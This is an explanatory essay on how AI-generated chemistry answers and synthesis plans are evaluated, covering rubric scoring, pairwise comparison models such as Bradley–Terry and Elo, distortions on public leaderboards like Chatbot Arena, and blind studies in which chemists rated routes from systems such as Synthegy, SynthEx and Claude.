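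Wording the mechanism item more strictly, so that it gives credit only for a step that actually happens, would drop A to 5 and tie it with the others. Changing the weights also helps. With 4 points for the route, 2 each for the mechanism and competing reactions, and 1 each for the last two items, A scores 6 while B and C score 6.5. The correct answers now rank higher, but only by half a point, and no answer passes.

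A veto criterion makes the difference much larger. If the chemist adds a rule that an answer scores 0 when its reaction gives mainly something other than the target, A scores 0 while B and C keep their 5 points. B and C still fail because they leave out most of the procedure, which seems fair if the person asking needs one. A milder rule could cap A's total at, say, 3, so that A still gets some credit for its correct material.

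The chemists in *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* graded each synthesis route by its worst step, which is also a kind of veto. By contrast, the rubric in *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, has no caps or deductions, but it reports scientific quality (75 points) separately from research execution (25 points). This makes it harder for good execution to hide poor science, although other quality points can still offset a fatal error within the quality score.

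An additive rubric can leave an error unpenalized, as OpenAI's sample answer on phthalocyanines shows. The answer states that electron-donating groups lower the energy of the molecule's lowest empty orbital, but they usually raise it. That energy largely determines how easily the molecule accepts an electron, so the error is most relevant to the electrochemistry item, where the answer still earned half credit.

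At the other extreme, a rubric can fail an answer for missing any single item. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), from the Apodex developers, tests agents on 97 scientific data-analysis tasks and reports both an average score and the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement. In analytical chemistry, the highest average score was 87.6 out of 100, but the highest pass rate was 4%, or one task in 23. In electrochemistry and environmental science, the figures were 94.9 and 0%. A nearly complete analysis may still be useful, so the pass rate probably understates what the agents can do, and the average overstates it. Failing an answer outright works best when it is limited to errors that make the rest of the answer worthless.

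Vetoes also make a grader's mistakes more damaging. A grader who trusted Pearson's steps would conclude that B gives mostly ethene. Because of that mistake, B would lose a point or two on the additive rubric but all its points with the veto.

### Good answers that no item covers

A rubric can list only the good answers its writer thought of. One FrontierScience problem asks, among other things, how a weak base (triethylamine) and a mild oxidant convert a soluble precursor into a polymer designed to conduct electricity. One rubric item gives a point for proposing that the base and the oxidant first form a charge-transfer complex, in which one partly gives electrons to the other. The next gives a point for describing how that complex activates the polymer.

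A chemist might instead propose that the base removes a few protons at a time and that the oxidant consumes the resulting anions as they form, which keeps the reaction going. This explanation could fit the same observations but would lose both points. The two rubric items also aren't really independent, since an answer that misses the first can hardly earn the second.

ChemInsight grades written explanations more harshly. Hu and colleagues instruct the model judge to give zero to an answer that introduces concepts found in neither the question nor the reference, even if they are true. They added this rule to stop models from padding their answers with invented material, and they acknowledge that the judge may mark down sound reasoning that departs from the reference.

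### Weights that miss what matters

The polymer rubric has ten items worth one point each, three of them on the mechanism. With a pass mark of 7, an answer could get the whole mechanism wrong and still pass by earning every other point. Most chemists would probably object, because the problem asks for the complete mechanism. Weighting the mechanism items more heavily, or requiring a minimum score on them, would prevent such an answer from passing.

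Exam marks have a similar problem. In ChemO, a problem on cage-like palladium compounds is worth 111 of the 385 points, and one on the energy needed to desalinate water is worth 16. The same percentage improvement therefore raises a model's total almost seven times as much on the first problem. Only four of the exam's 59 parts test mechanistic reasoning, so a high ChemO total is weak evidence that a model explains mechanisms well.

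### Points for keywords

Models can also earn points by mentioning the right terms. ChemInsight's gold-catalysis bundle includes a question about why two similar starting materials give different products. According to the reference answer, one contains a highly strained three-membered ring that expands quickly, while the other contains a four-membered ring that has less driving force to expand, so a different rearrangement happens first. The key lists five keywords and gives full credit for any one of them. The judge's instructions require a clear explanation, but an answer that explained only the strain in the three-membered ring, which is half of the comparison, could still get full marks.

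An answer can satisfy some rubric items by repeating the question. The phthalocyanine problem includes the information that traditional methods build the ring in one step and limit its structural diversity, and that controlled changes at the bridging positions would be an advance. The first rubric item gives a point for explaining that traditional synthesis is a one-step process with little control over those positions. OpenAI's sample answer earned the full point with a near-paraphrase of the question.

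This favours long answers because every extra statement is another chance to match an item, and a wrong one often loses no points. Deducting points for false statements can reduce the incentive to add them. In a search benchmark described in *Apodex 1.1*, each task is scored between −1 and 1, and incorrect assertions can push the score below zero to discourage exhaustive guessing. The same rule would work in chemistry only if the grader could recognise false statements that the rubric's writer had not anticipated.

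## Why compare two answers instead of scoring each?

Rubric totals are comparable only if graders apply the scale in the same way, and often they don't. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 examiners graded each of 15 scripts with a model solution but no point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. A single grader's scores can also vary. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, a person may rate the same things differently on different days.

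Comparing answers removes part of this problem. Suppose a strict chemist and a generous one both think answer C to the ether question (ethanol plus isobutene) is slightly better than answer B (the one-line Williamson synthesis). The strict chemist would give C 5 points and B 4, and the generous one would give them 8 and 7. If the strict chemist grades only C and the generous one grades only B, B wins by 7 to 5. If each of them compares the two answers, both choose C. A grader's strictness doesn't affect the choice as long as it applies equally to both answers.

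### Thurstone's law

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that a person who compares the same two samples of handwriting on different occasions will not always prefer the same one. He assumed that the quality a judge perceives in a sample fluctuates around a typical value, following a bell curve. If two samples have similar typical values, the fluctuations often reverse their order. If the values are far apart, this rarely happens. The share of verdicts that each sample wins therefore reveals the distance between them:

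S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions fluctuate, and *r* is the correlation between those fluctuations. x₁₂ comes from a table of the bell curve and depends on how often the judge prefers sample 1. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are equal in size and uncorrelated, and the formula becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂, in units of σ. If the judge prefers sample 1 in 76% of comparisons, x₁₂ is 0.71 and the samples are one unit apart.

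In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective", but added that the method includes checks of its own consistency. For example, if sample 1 is one unit above sample 2 and sample 2 is one unit above sample 3, the judge should prefer sample 1 to sample 3 about 92% of the time. If the actual figure is very different, a single scale doesn't describe the judgments.

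Experiments support the idea that people compare better than they score, at least on simple tasks. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers gave a number for each item, and others picked the item with the higher value from each pair. The team converted the numbers into comparisons so that it could measure both groups' errors the same way. Workers who estimated distances between cities put pairs of distances in the wrong order 46% of the time, while those who compared distances directly were wrong 17% of the time. Comparing was also faster in all seven experiments.

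The advantage of comparisons was smallest for rating advertising taglines, the task closest to judging written answers. Taglines have no correct rating, so the team measured how often workers disagreed, which was 31% for scores and 29% for comparisons. Unlike a score, a comparison also shows only which item is better, not by how much. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known values before choosing one.

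Specialists in assessment still disagree about how strong the case for comparison is. AQA, an English exam board, reports in *Comparative Judgement* the complaint that the psychological claim usually rests on two psychologists, Thurstone and Donald Laming. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) questioned the usual arguments for the method in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, and Jones and Inglis (2023) replied with findings from a decade of research in *The validity of comparative judgement*.

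### Comparing students' accounts of an experiment

In a study by McMahon and Jones (2015), *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment*, 154 students aged 14 and 15 at an Irish school did a chemistry experiment on how well potassium chloride dissolves. In the next lesson they wrote it up under exam conditions, answering three questions that needed short factual answers and one that was more open. Five teachers then compared the anonymous accounts online in pairs and chose the one in each pair that showed more scientific understanding. They judged 1,550 of the 11,781 possible pairs, so each account came up about 20 times. Two of the teachers also marked every account with an ordinary mark scheme.

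The comparisons and the marks mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.72. Most of the striking exceptions arose because the teachers, when comparing whole accounts, evidently gave more weight to explanation than to recall. Three students with middling or high marks ranked low because they had earned most of their marks on the factual questions and done badly on the open one. A fourth did poorly on two factual questions but ranked second overall because the teachers thought her method showed sound understanding. Marks on the open question alone explained 52% of the variation in the comparison results, and marks on all four questions together explained 60%.

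Thirty-seven students judged the same accounts, making 3,722 comparisons. Their ranking correlated well with the teachers' (0.74), but their priorities differed, as they gave the first two factual questions about as much weight as the open one. Comparisons therefore measure what the judges value, which depends partly on how much they know.

Judging took the teachers about 14 hours in total, while marking took about three and would have taken about six if every account had been marked twice. AQA considers judging too expensive for large-scale exam marking, but has used it to check grade boundaries in English and has explored doing so in chemistry.

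McMahon and Jones estimated the reliability of their ranking at 0.87, meaning about 87% of the variation in the accounts' scores reflected real differences rather than measurement error. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and recommend a reliability of at least 0.8. They found that ten comparisons per item, the ratio McMahon and Jones used, are generally enough. But the Irish study was small, and its two markers had also taken part in the judging. Jones also advises the company that owns the judging website.

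### From verdicts to ratings

To turn verdicts on many different pairs into one ranking, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength, *p*, and predicts the outcome of a comparison as follows:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

A model with strength 3 should beat a model with strength 2 in 3/(3+2), or 60%, of comparisons. A program estimates the strengths by starting with a guess and predicting how many comparisons each model should have won. It then raises the strength of models that won more than predicted, lowers the strength of those that won fewer, and repeats this until the strengths barely change. Because the predictions depend on the opponents' strengths, winning 60% of comparisons against strong models gives a model a higher strength than winning 60% against weak ones.

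The model can also rank competitors that have not been compared directly. Suppose competitor K beats L in 60 of 100 comparisons, and L beats M in 60 of 100. K is then 1.5 times as strong as L and 2.25 times as strong as M, so it should beat M in 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of comparisons. This works only if a chain of comparisons links every competitor. A competitor that has won every comparison has no finite strength estimate, because raising its strength always improves the fit.

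Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

*R* = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀ *p*

The prediction then depends only on the gap between two ratings:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and 1/1.56 is 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win 64% of the time. The 1500 is arbitrary, and adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change any of the predictions, so a rating of 1700 doesn't show that a model's chemistry is good. If all models improved equally, their ratings would stay the same.

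### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose that chemists compare two models on 100 questions and prefer the first on 60 of them. The rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.60/0.40), or about 70 points. The 95% interval for the win rate is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

which runs from about 50% to 70%. In rating points, the gap could be anything from 3 to 144. The first model is probably better, but it may be only slightly better.

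Closer contests need many more comparisons. A standard formula gives the number required to distinguish a true win rate from 50%:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*²

Here *d* is the win rate's distance from 50%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a model that wins 55% of the time, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 780.

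| Rating gap | Win rate of the better model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | 19,600 |
| 35 | 55% | 780 |
| 70 | 60% | 200 |
| 100 | 64% | 100 |
| 200 | 76% | 30 |

These figures assume that the comparisons are independent. If 13 chemists each read the same 60 pairs of answers, they produce 780 verdicts but cover only 60 questions. Those verdicts would show fairly precisely what chemists think of those answers, but much less precisely how the two models perform in chemistry in general.

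### A sound protocol and a real arena

Before collecting verdicts, the organisers have to decide which quality the judges will compare. Thurstone called this the first requirement, and he allowed any quality that a sample can have more or less of. A question such as "Which answer explains the mechanism more correctly?" specifies the quality, so judges don't each have to choose their own, as they would if asked "Which answer is better?"

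The judges should work separately and should not know which model wrote which answer. Placing the answers on the left or right at random keeps a judge's habit of favouring one side from consistently helping the same model. *Open Rubric System* (2026), which uses models as judges, shows each pair in both orders and declares a winner only if both verdicts agree. Otherwise it records a tie. A chemist would remember the first reading, so with human judges it makes more sense to show half of them one order and half the other.

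Thurstone's law did not allow a verdict of "equal", but chemists sometimes can't tell which of two answers is better, and forcing them to choose adds random votes. A common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Judges also need a way to say that both answers are wrong. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. According to genai4a11's *Chatbot Arena*, the site offers four buttons: one for each model, "Tie" and "Both are bad".

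Votes that both answers are wrong are worth reporting separately. Suppose that in 100 comparisons, chemists prefer the first model 30 times and the second 20 times, call 10 ties, and find both answers wrong 40 times. If ties and "both wrong" votes count as half a win for each model, the first model wins 55% to 45%, an ordinary leaderboard result. A chemist deciding whether to use either model would care more that both were wrong in 40 of the 100 comparisons.

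Chemistry Arena applies the same idea to chemistry, with voting open to the public. According to its *Methodology*, each session starts with a randomly chosen question that goes to four models. The first two answers to finish appear side by side in random order, with the models' names hidden until after the vote, and the user picks the better one. Later rounds pair winners with winners and losers with losers, for a total of five comparisons. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and converts the estimated strengths to an Elo-style scale centred on 1500.

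The blinding and random order are sound, but two of the limitations the site lists are serious. The rankings reflect preferences rather than objective correctness, and the voters' expertise varies. The Irish study suggests that this variation could affect the rankings, since less expert judges gave more weight to recall. The site calls its evaluation "Bias-Free", but although hiding the models' names prevents brand loyalty from influencing votes, a preference for long or confident answers can still affect them.

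The tournament format also makes the ratings look more precise than they are. One user judges five of the six possible pairs among four models on a single question, so the verdicts are far from independent. If that user misunderstands the chemistry, several verdicts may be wrong together. A model keeps its "New" label until it has had 50 comparisons. Even if those were independent, a model that had won half of them would have a 95% interval of about ±100 rating points. The methodology also describes no option for ties or for two wrong answers.

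### Rubrics and comparisons on the same work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same tasks with experts from the same pool. The tasks came from law, where, as in chemistry, a good answer has no single wording. The team took 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three quality levels. The prompts asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and depth of analysis. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers. On each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with an expert-written rubric or compared the three answers in pairs.

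| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers placed in the intended order (chance = 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The gap for any one judge is smaller than the second row suggests. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 votes per task. If every lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling votes can thus produce an almost perfect ranking even when each judge is wrong a third of the time. Averaging more rubric scores doesn't help in the same way if the rubric's items miss the qualities that distinguish the answers. The two answers earned equal points in about three-quarters of item-by-item comparisons between quality levels.

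Answer length is the biggest problem with this result. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a judge who always chose the longer text would have been right almost every time. To test this, Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge 300 pairs again after replacing the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

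If length helps an answer as much as it hurts its rival, averaging the two figures cancels the effect of length and gives a win rate of 57%. That isn't much better than the rubric's 54.2%, though the 300 pairs are not a random sample of the original ones. The rewritten answers may have been better as well as longer, since a longer answer can include more analysis. Yang and colleagues can't separate the two effects, and they write that lawyers may have judged quickly partly because they used length as a shortcut.

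Nagl raises other objections. The instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, but real answers tend to be strong in some respects and weak in others, and a rubric is better at showing which. Nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers, so the experiment may show only that these rubrics were poor. A preference alone also gives a student no reasons and no grade that would still hold in a different group.

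Nagl's last point matters for model developers too. If a model loses 60% of its comparisons, its developers know that something is wrong, but not whether it is the choice of reagents, the account of the mechanism or the length. A rubric can show which. Comparisons can also use a rubric. Nagl cites a study of American law exams in which a model that compared answers using the professor's rubric did about as well as one that scored them with it.

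### When the winner is wrong

*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, points out that a method can win most comparisons without being good, if the method it is compared with is even worse. Answer A to the ether question, the detailed procedure that mostly makes isobutene, would easily beat an answer that proposed heating ethanol with table salt. Wins over a few such answers would give it a high rating.

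Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. Suppose 70% of voters on an open site prefer A, which would make the wrong product, to B, which is correct but very short. After 10,000 votes, the confidence interval would run from 69% to 71%, which is a precise estimate of the voters' preference but not evidence that A is correct.

Judges can avoid much of this by checking correctness first. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) finds a similar division of labour useful for scoring in general. Ratings take little effort and sort items roughly, but they do not reliably separate the best ones. Comparisons take more effort but help with that. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) adds that a comparison can be wasted on what turn out to be the two worst items. For the ether, a chemist could reject A with one pass-or-fail judgment and then compare B and C.

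### Preferences that go in a circle

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor has a single strength. Long chemistry answers have several qualities, and their order may differ from one quality to the next. Here are the ranks of three other answers, X, Y and Z, with 1 as the best:

| | Depth | Correctness | Practicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

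Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on more of three qualities: depth, correctness and practicality. X beats Y on depth and correctness, Y beats Z on depth and practicality, and Z beats X on correctness and practicality. The preferences form a circle, and Y beats Z even though Y is the least correct answer and Z is the most correct.

Three chemists can produce the same circle even if each of them is consistent. If one cares only about depth, one only about correctness and one only about practicality, each pair of answers gets a two-to-one vote, with the same winners as before. Thurstone anticipated something like this when he considered it safe to apply his law to a group of judges as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A panel that mixes academic chemists, who may care most about mechanisms, with industrial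 chemists, who may care most about yield and cost, could be split in this way.

When every vote follows the circle, each answer wins half of its comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even though one answer in each pair always wins. Comparing predicted and observed win rates for each pair reveals the error. Asking separately about depth, correctness and practicality avoids it, because the answers have a clear, though different, order on each. A chemist who intends to run the reaction would then start from the correctness ranking and choose Z.

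### Distorted leaderboards

Chatbot Arena provides the best evidence of how open voting can go wrong. In their presentation *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report more than 1.5 million votes and describe human satisfaction as the ultimate measure of a model. High Arena rankings attract publicity, which gives companies a reason to pursue them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

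Publishing the best of many scores raises a rating even if the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. In one test, two copies of the same Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With that much noise, a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score could expect to gain about 20 points. Versions that differ can give a wider range of scores to choose from. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

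Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some models more often than others. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Such uneven exposure affects the accuracy of the ratings as well as fairness. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, worked better when the numbers were uneven.

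Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its results on other tasks improved little. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the released version of Llama 4 had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower.

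The site, now called Arena, still publishes rankings, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models and method changes up to late October. Arena has also released its ranking code, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can check how it turns votes into ratings. However, the code alone doesn't show how many private versions of a model a company tried first.

A small specialist arena is easier to distort because each vote counts for more. Suppose a model on a chemistry site has won 25 of 50 comparisons against equally rated opponents. Ten extra votes from people who recognise its writing style and want it to win would bring it to 35 wins out of 60 and raise its rating by about 58 points.

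## What have blind comparisons by chemists found?

A few research teams have recruited chemists to judge synthesis plans without knowing where each plan came from, unlike open voting sites, where anyone can vote. These studies are small, and the tasks range from judging single reactions to judging complete plans for molecules that the chemists' own laboratories had already made.

### Synthegy and the 71.2% figure

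Planning software can generate many routes to a molecule, but it struggles with requests such as "form this ring early". Bran and colleagues built Synthegy to handle such requests and published their paper in *Matter* in April 2026. *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where they work, explains the procedure. The chemist names a target molecule and writes an instruction in ordinary language, for example to avoid unnecessary protecting groups (temporary caps on sensitive parts of a molecule). Conventional software generates candidate routes, and Synthegy converts each one into text. A language model then scores how well each route follows the instruction and explains the score, so the chemist can sort or filter the routes. Because the language model only judges routes, it cannot write the impossible structures that spoil many model-written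 mechanisms.

A synthesis route can follow a chemist's instruction and still fail in the lab. Suppose a chemist asks for a route to tert-butyl ethyl ether that forms the bond between the oxygen and the tert-butyl group. Answer A (sodium ethoxide and tert-butyl bromide) and answer C (ethanol and isobutene) both aim to form that bond, while answer B (potassium tert-butoxide and bromoethane) forms the bond between the oxygen and the ethyl group instead. A score based only on the instruction would put A, which mostly gives isobutene, above B, which works. According to EPFL, Synthegy can also assess feasibility, so a careful chemist would ask for that too.

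To test the scores, the team ran a double-blind study, a term that usually means neither the judges nor the people running the session know which option is which. Thirty-six chemists gave 368 valid evaluations, and their judgements matched Synthegy's 71.2% of the time on average. When the choice is between two routes, tossing a coin would match half the time, so the chance-corrected figure is

(0.712 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.42

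A system that recognised the chemist's favourite in 42% of cases and guessed in the rest would do equally well.

If all 368 evaluations were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 76%. They are not independent, because each chemist gave about ten. A chemist who cares a lot about short routes will bring that preference to all ten, so the tenth verdict adds less information than the first. Several verdicts on the same pair overlap in the same way. A standard correction replaces the number of verdicts, *n*, with a smaller effective number:

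*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of verdicts in each cluster (per chemist or per pair) and *ρ* is how similar verdicts within a cluster are, from 0 to 1. The correlations below and the 40 pairs are assumptions chosen to show the size of the effect.

| Assumption | Effective number of verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts independent | 368 | 67–76% |
| Ten per chemist, *ρ* = 0.1 | 190 | 65–78% |
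| 40 pairs with nine verdicts each, *ρ* = 0.3 | 106 | 63–80% |
| 40 pairs, verdicts on each pair identical | 40 | 57–85% |

Even the widest interval stays above 50%, so Synthegy almost certainly does better than guessing, but the study's estimate of how much better isn't precise to within a few points.

The 71.2% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the chemists agreed with one another, which EPFL doesn't give in its summary. If they were unanimous on every pair, Synthegy got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong. If instead they were unanimous on 60 pairs out of 100 and split evenly on the other 40, even a perfect system could match only 80% of verdicts, and 71.2% would mean that Synthegy chose correctly on about 51 of the 60 unanimous pairs. The percentage also depends on which language model does the scoring, since larger and more advanced models did best and small ones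 showed little ability.

### SynthEx and the key steps of natural-product syntheses

Synthegy picks among routes that other software has proposed, whereas SynthEx, from the same laboratory, has a language model write them. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthEx's five agents, all running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without web access. One proposes three strategies for the target, each centred on a key step. Another expands a strategy into a full route, writing each reaction as a list of edits to atoms and bonds that software then applies. A critic flags steps that it predicts will fail, an editor repairs them, and an analyst scores the finished route.

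The team ran SynthEx on 1,098 natural products (molecules made by living things) that had no completed synthesis listed in a reference database. It found complete routes to purchasable materials for 63.9% of them, with help from a conventional planner, AiZynthFinder, on the simpler fragments. AiZynthFinder alone found complete routes for 13.8%. As with closure in Rachel, finding a complete route doesn't show that its reactions would work. The share of steps flagged by the critic fell from about 27% to 6% after six rounds of repair, but the same language model found the faults and fixed them.

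Armstrong and colleagues therefore asked chemists. They collected 145 syntheses published after Gemini's stated training cutoff of January 2025, so the model had probably not read them. They could extract a key step, the reaction on which the whole route depends, from 138 of these. SynthEx returned a route to the same target in 70 cases, and a language model judged that its strategy matched the published one in 47 of those. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the key steps of the published routes, and SynthEx identified the key steps of its own routes. After the team removed some routine reactions and duplicates, 148 steps remained.

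Ten chemists from three academic groups that specialise in total synthesis (building natural products from simple materials) then rated the steps in a web application. They saw one step at a time, in scrambled order. The same software drew every reaction, and neither the file names nor the text strings gave away the source. Each step got a score from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- Feasibility: whether the reaction would work as drawn, which includes whether any conditions could give the required selectivity.
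- Strategic value: how much the step does to build the target.
- Elegance: a general impression of the design, asked last so that it would colour the other scores less.
- Overall: whether the chemist would run the step.

The panel produced 1,040 ratings. Nobody chose between two steps directly, so the comparison comes from the statistics afterwards. The team used Cliff's delta, which considers every possible pairing of a SynthEx step with a published one:

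*δ* = P(SynthEx step scores higher) − P(published step scores higher)

A delta of 0 means neither source tends to win, and −1 means the published step always wins. Without ties, a delta of −0.14 would mean the published step won 57% of the pairings.

| Scale | *δ* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | −0.01 | −0.09 to +0.08 |
| Strategic value | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.03 |
| Elegance | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.03 |
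| Overall | −0.09 | −0.14 to +0.01 |

Only strategic value shows a clear gap, a small one in favour of the published steps. The team also trained a simple classifier to predict a step's source from its four average scores, and it did no better than chance. This is a good result for a system whose routes have never been tested in a laboratory, and the blinding was careful by the standards of the field. Chemists who follow the total-synthesis literature might still have recognised some published steps, but if so, this evidently didn't raise those scores enough for the classifier to beat chance.

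The intervals are narrower than they should be for anyone who wants to generalise, however. To calculate them, the team repeatedly redrew the panel of raters but always kept the same 148 steps. That shows what a different panel might have said about these steps, but not what would happen with other molecules. About two-thirds of the ratings were of SynthEx steps, which suggests roughly 96 SynthEx steps and 52 published ones. With those numbers, the chance variation between steps gives a margin of about

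1.96 × √((96 + 52 + 1) / (3 × 96 × 52)) = 0.20

either way. On that reckoning, the gap in strategic value could be zero, and the overall gap could be as large as −0.29. The data are compatible with parity, but also with a moderate human advantage.

Disagreement among the raters further weakens the case for parity. Random noise in the scores pulls delta towards zero, so a panel rating at random would also have found SynthEx equal to the published work. This panel did better than random, but all 148 steps it rated came from SynthEx or published syntheses. Including deliberately flawed steps, such as an SN2 reaction at a tertiary carbon, would have shown how reliably these chemists mark down bad chemistry.

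The raters gave SynthEx's key steps the same feasibility scores as the published ones, although every published step has worked at least once and nobody has tried SynthEx's. Either SynthEx's steps are about as likely to work, or ten specialists can't tell from drawings which reactions have worked and which only look as if they should. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

The case of melonine, a natural product with five rings, shows that good chemists can misjudge a reaction on paper. Jieping Zhu's group, which also took part in the SynthEx study, tried to close one ring by imitating the way the molecule is thought to form in nature. The reaction failed because two parts of the molecule got in each other's way. SynthEx's plan independently uses the same ring closure, but with a double bond instead of a single bond in the linking chain, which should remove the clash. Zhu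 considers this more likely to succeed and intends to test it, though his group evidently thought the original reaction was worth trying too.

### Why the strategies had to match

The ether question shows what Armstrong and colleagues gained by comparing only routes with the same strategy. B and C form different bonds, so a chemist who rated B's step above C's might think it the sounder reaction, or might prefer not to handle isobutene gas. A and C form the same bond, so if a chemist rates C higher than A, the strategy can't be the reason, and the score reflects the chemistry of the step.

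The comparison covers only the 47 targets with matching strategies, out of 138 with usable published key steps. For 68 of the others, SynthEx returned no route to the same target, and for the remaining 23 it used a different strategy. A different strategy may still be good, but the panel did not rate those cases. The result therefore shows how good SynthEx's reactions are when it has found a strategy that human chemists also chose, but not how often it finds a good strategy. A language model decided which strategies matched, and a more lenient or stricter judgment would have changed the set of targets.

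Rating steps one by one leaves out most of what makes a route good, including the order of the reactions, the protecting groups and the total length. SynthEx's routes were frequently longer than the published ones. Armstrong and colleagues point out that chemists have usually spent months at the bench shortening a published synthesis, while SynthEx gives a first proposal. That is a fair explanation, but the extra steps still mean more work for a chemist who carries out the route.

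### Professors judging their own targets

In an Anthropic document, *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses*, Kamber (2026) reports a test with far fewer judges, who knew far more about each molecule. Three professors, Noah Burns of Stanford, Timothy Newhouse of Yale and Sarah Reisman of Caltech, supplied four targets from their groups' unpublished syntheses, either finished or still in progress. One was a membrane lipid with a 68-atom ring. For each target, three Claude models got a picture of the molecule, the same prompt and one attempt each. They could run code but had no access to the literature, and nobody edited their answers.

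All twelve runs gave a complete route, and each professor reviewed three routes per target, labelled only A, B and C. Burns called them "the kinds of initial retros [retrosynthetic plans] I expect from early-year grad students", and Newhouse also placed them at about the level of a beginning graduate student. Reisman thought the model could be a useful tool for her group's kind of work. In the Burns and Reisman tests, parts of several routes matched chemistry that the groups had used or investigated. The models had listed some of the steps that a professor doubted among those most likely to fail, which helps a chemist decide what to try first.

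The professors could check proposals against their own bench work, which the Synthegy and SynthEx chemists generally could not do. Since the syntheses were unpublished, the models couldn't have copied them from a paper. But only one person judged each target, and might well have favoured routes resembling the group's own. The labels hid which model wrote a route, but the professors knew that every route came from a machine. Because no human-written routes were included, the comparison to a "graduate student" is an impression rather than a measurement.

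The professors' verdicts sound much less favourable than the near-parity in SynthEx, but the two comparisons tested different systems and asked different questions. The professors judged whole routes of up to 35 steps. Kamber notes that in the Newhouse and Reisman tests the models stuck to well-precedented reactions, so the tests couldn't show whether the models can find a less obvious shortcut. An experienced chemist might reject a route even if every step in it is sound. This is consistent with the SynthEx panel's results, where the only clear preference for human work was on strategic value.

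### Which chemists, and how many?

Each study uses a different kind of expert. The SynthEx panel consisted entirely of total-synthesis specialists, who are well placed to judge a ring-forming step in a natural product but not obviously the right people to judge whether a factory could run it. The specialist who took the ChemExplain test did far worse outside his own field, so a qualification in chemistry is a poor guide to how reliable a verdict is on a given question. A sensible study would record each judge's field and match it to the targets, as the test with the three professors did in an extreme form.

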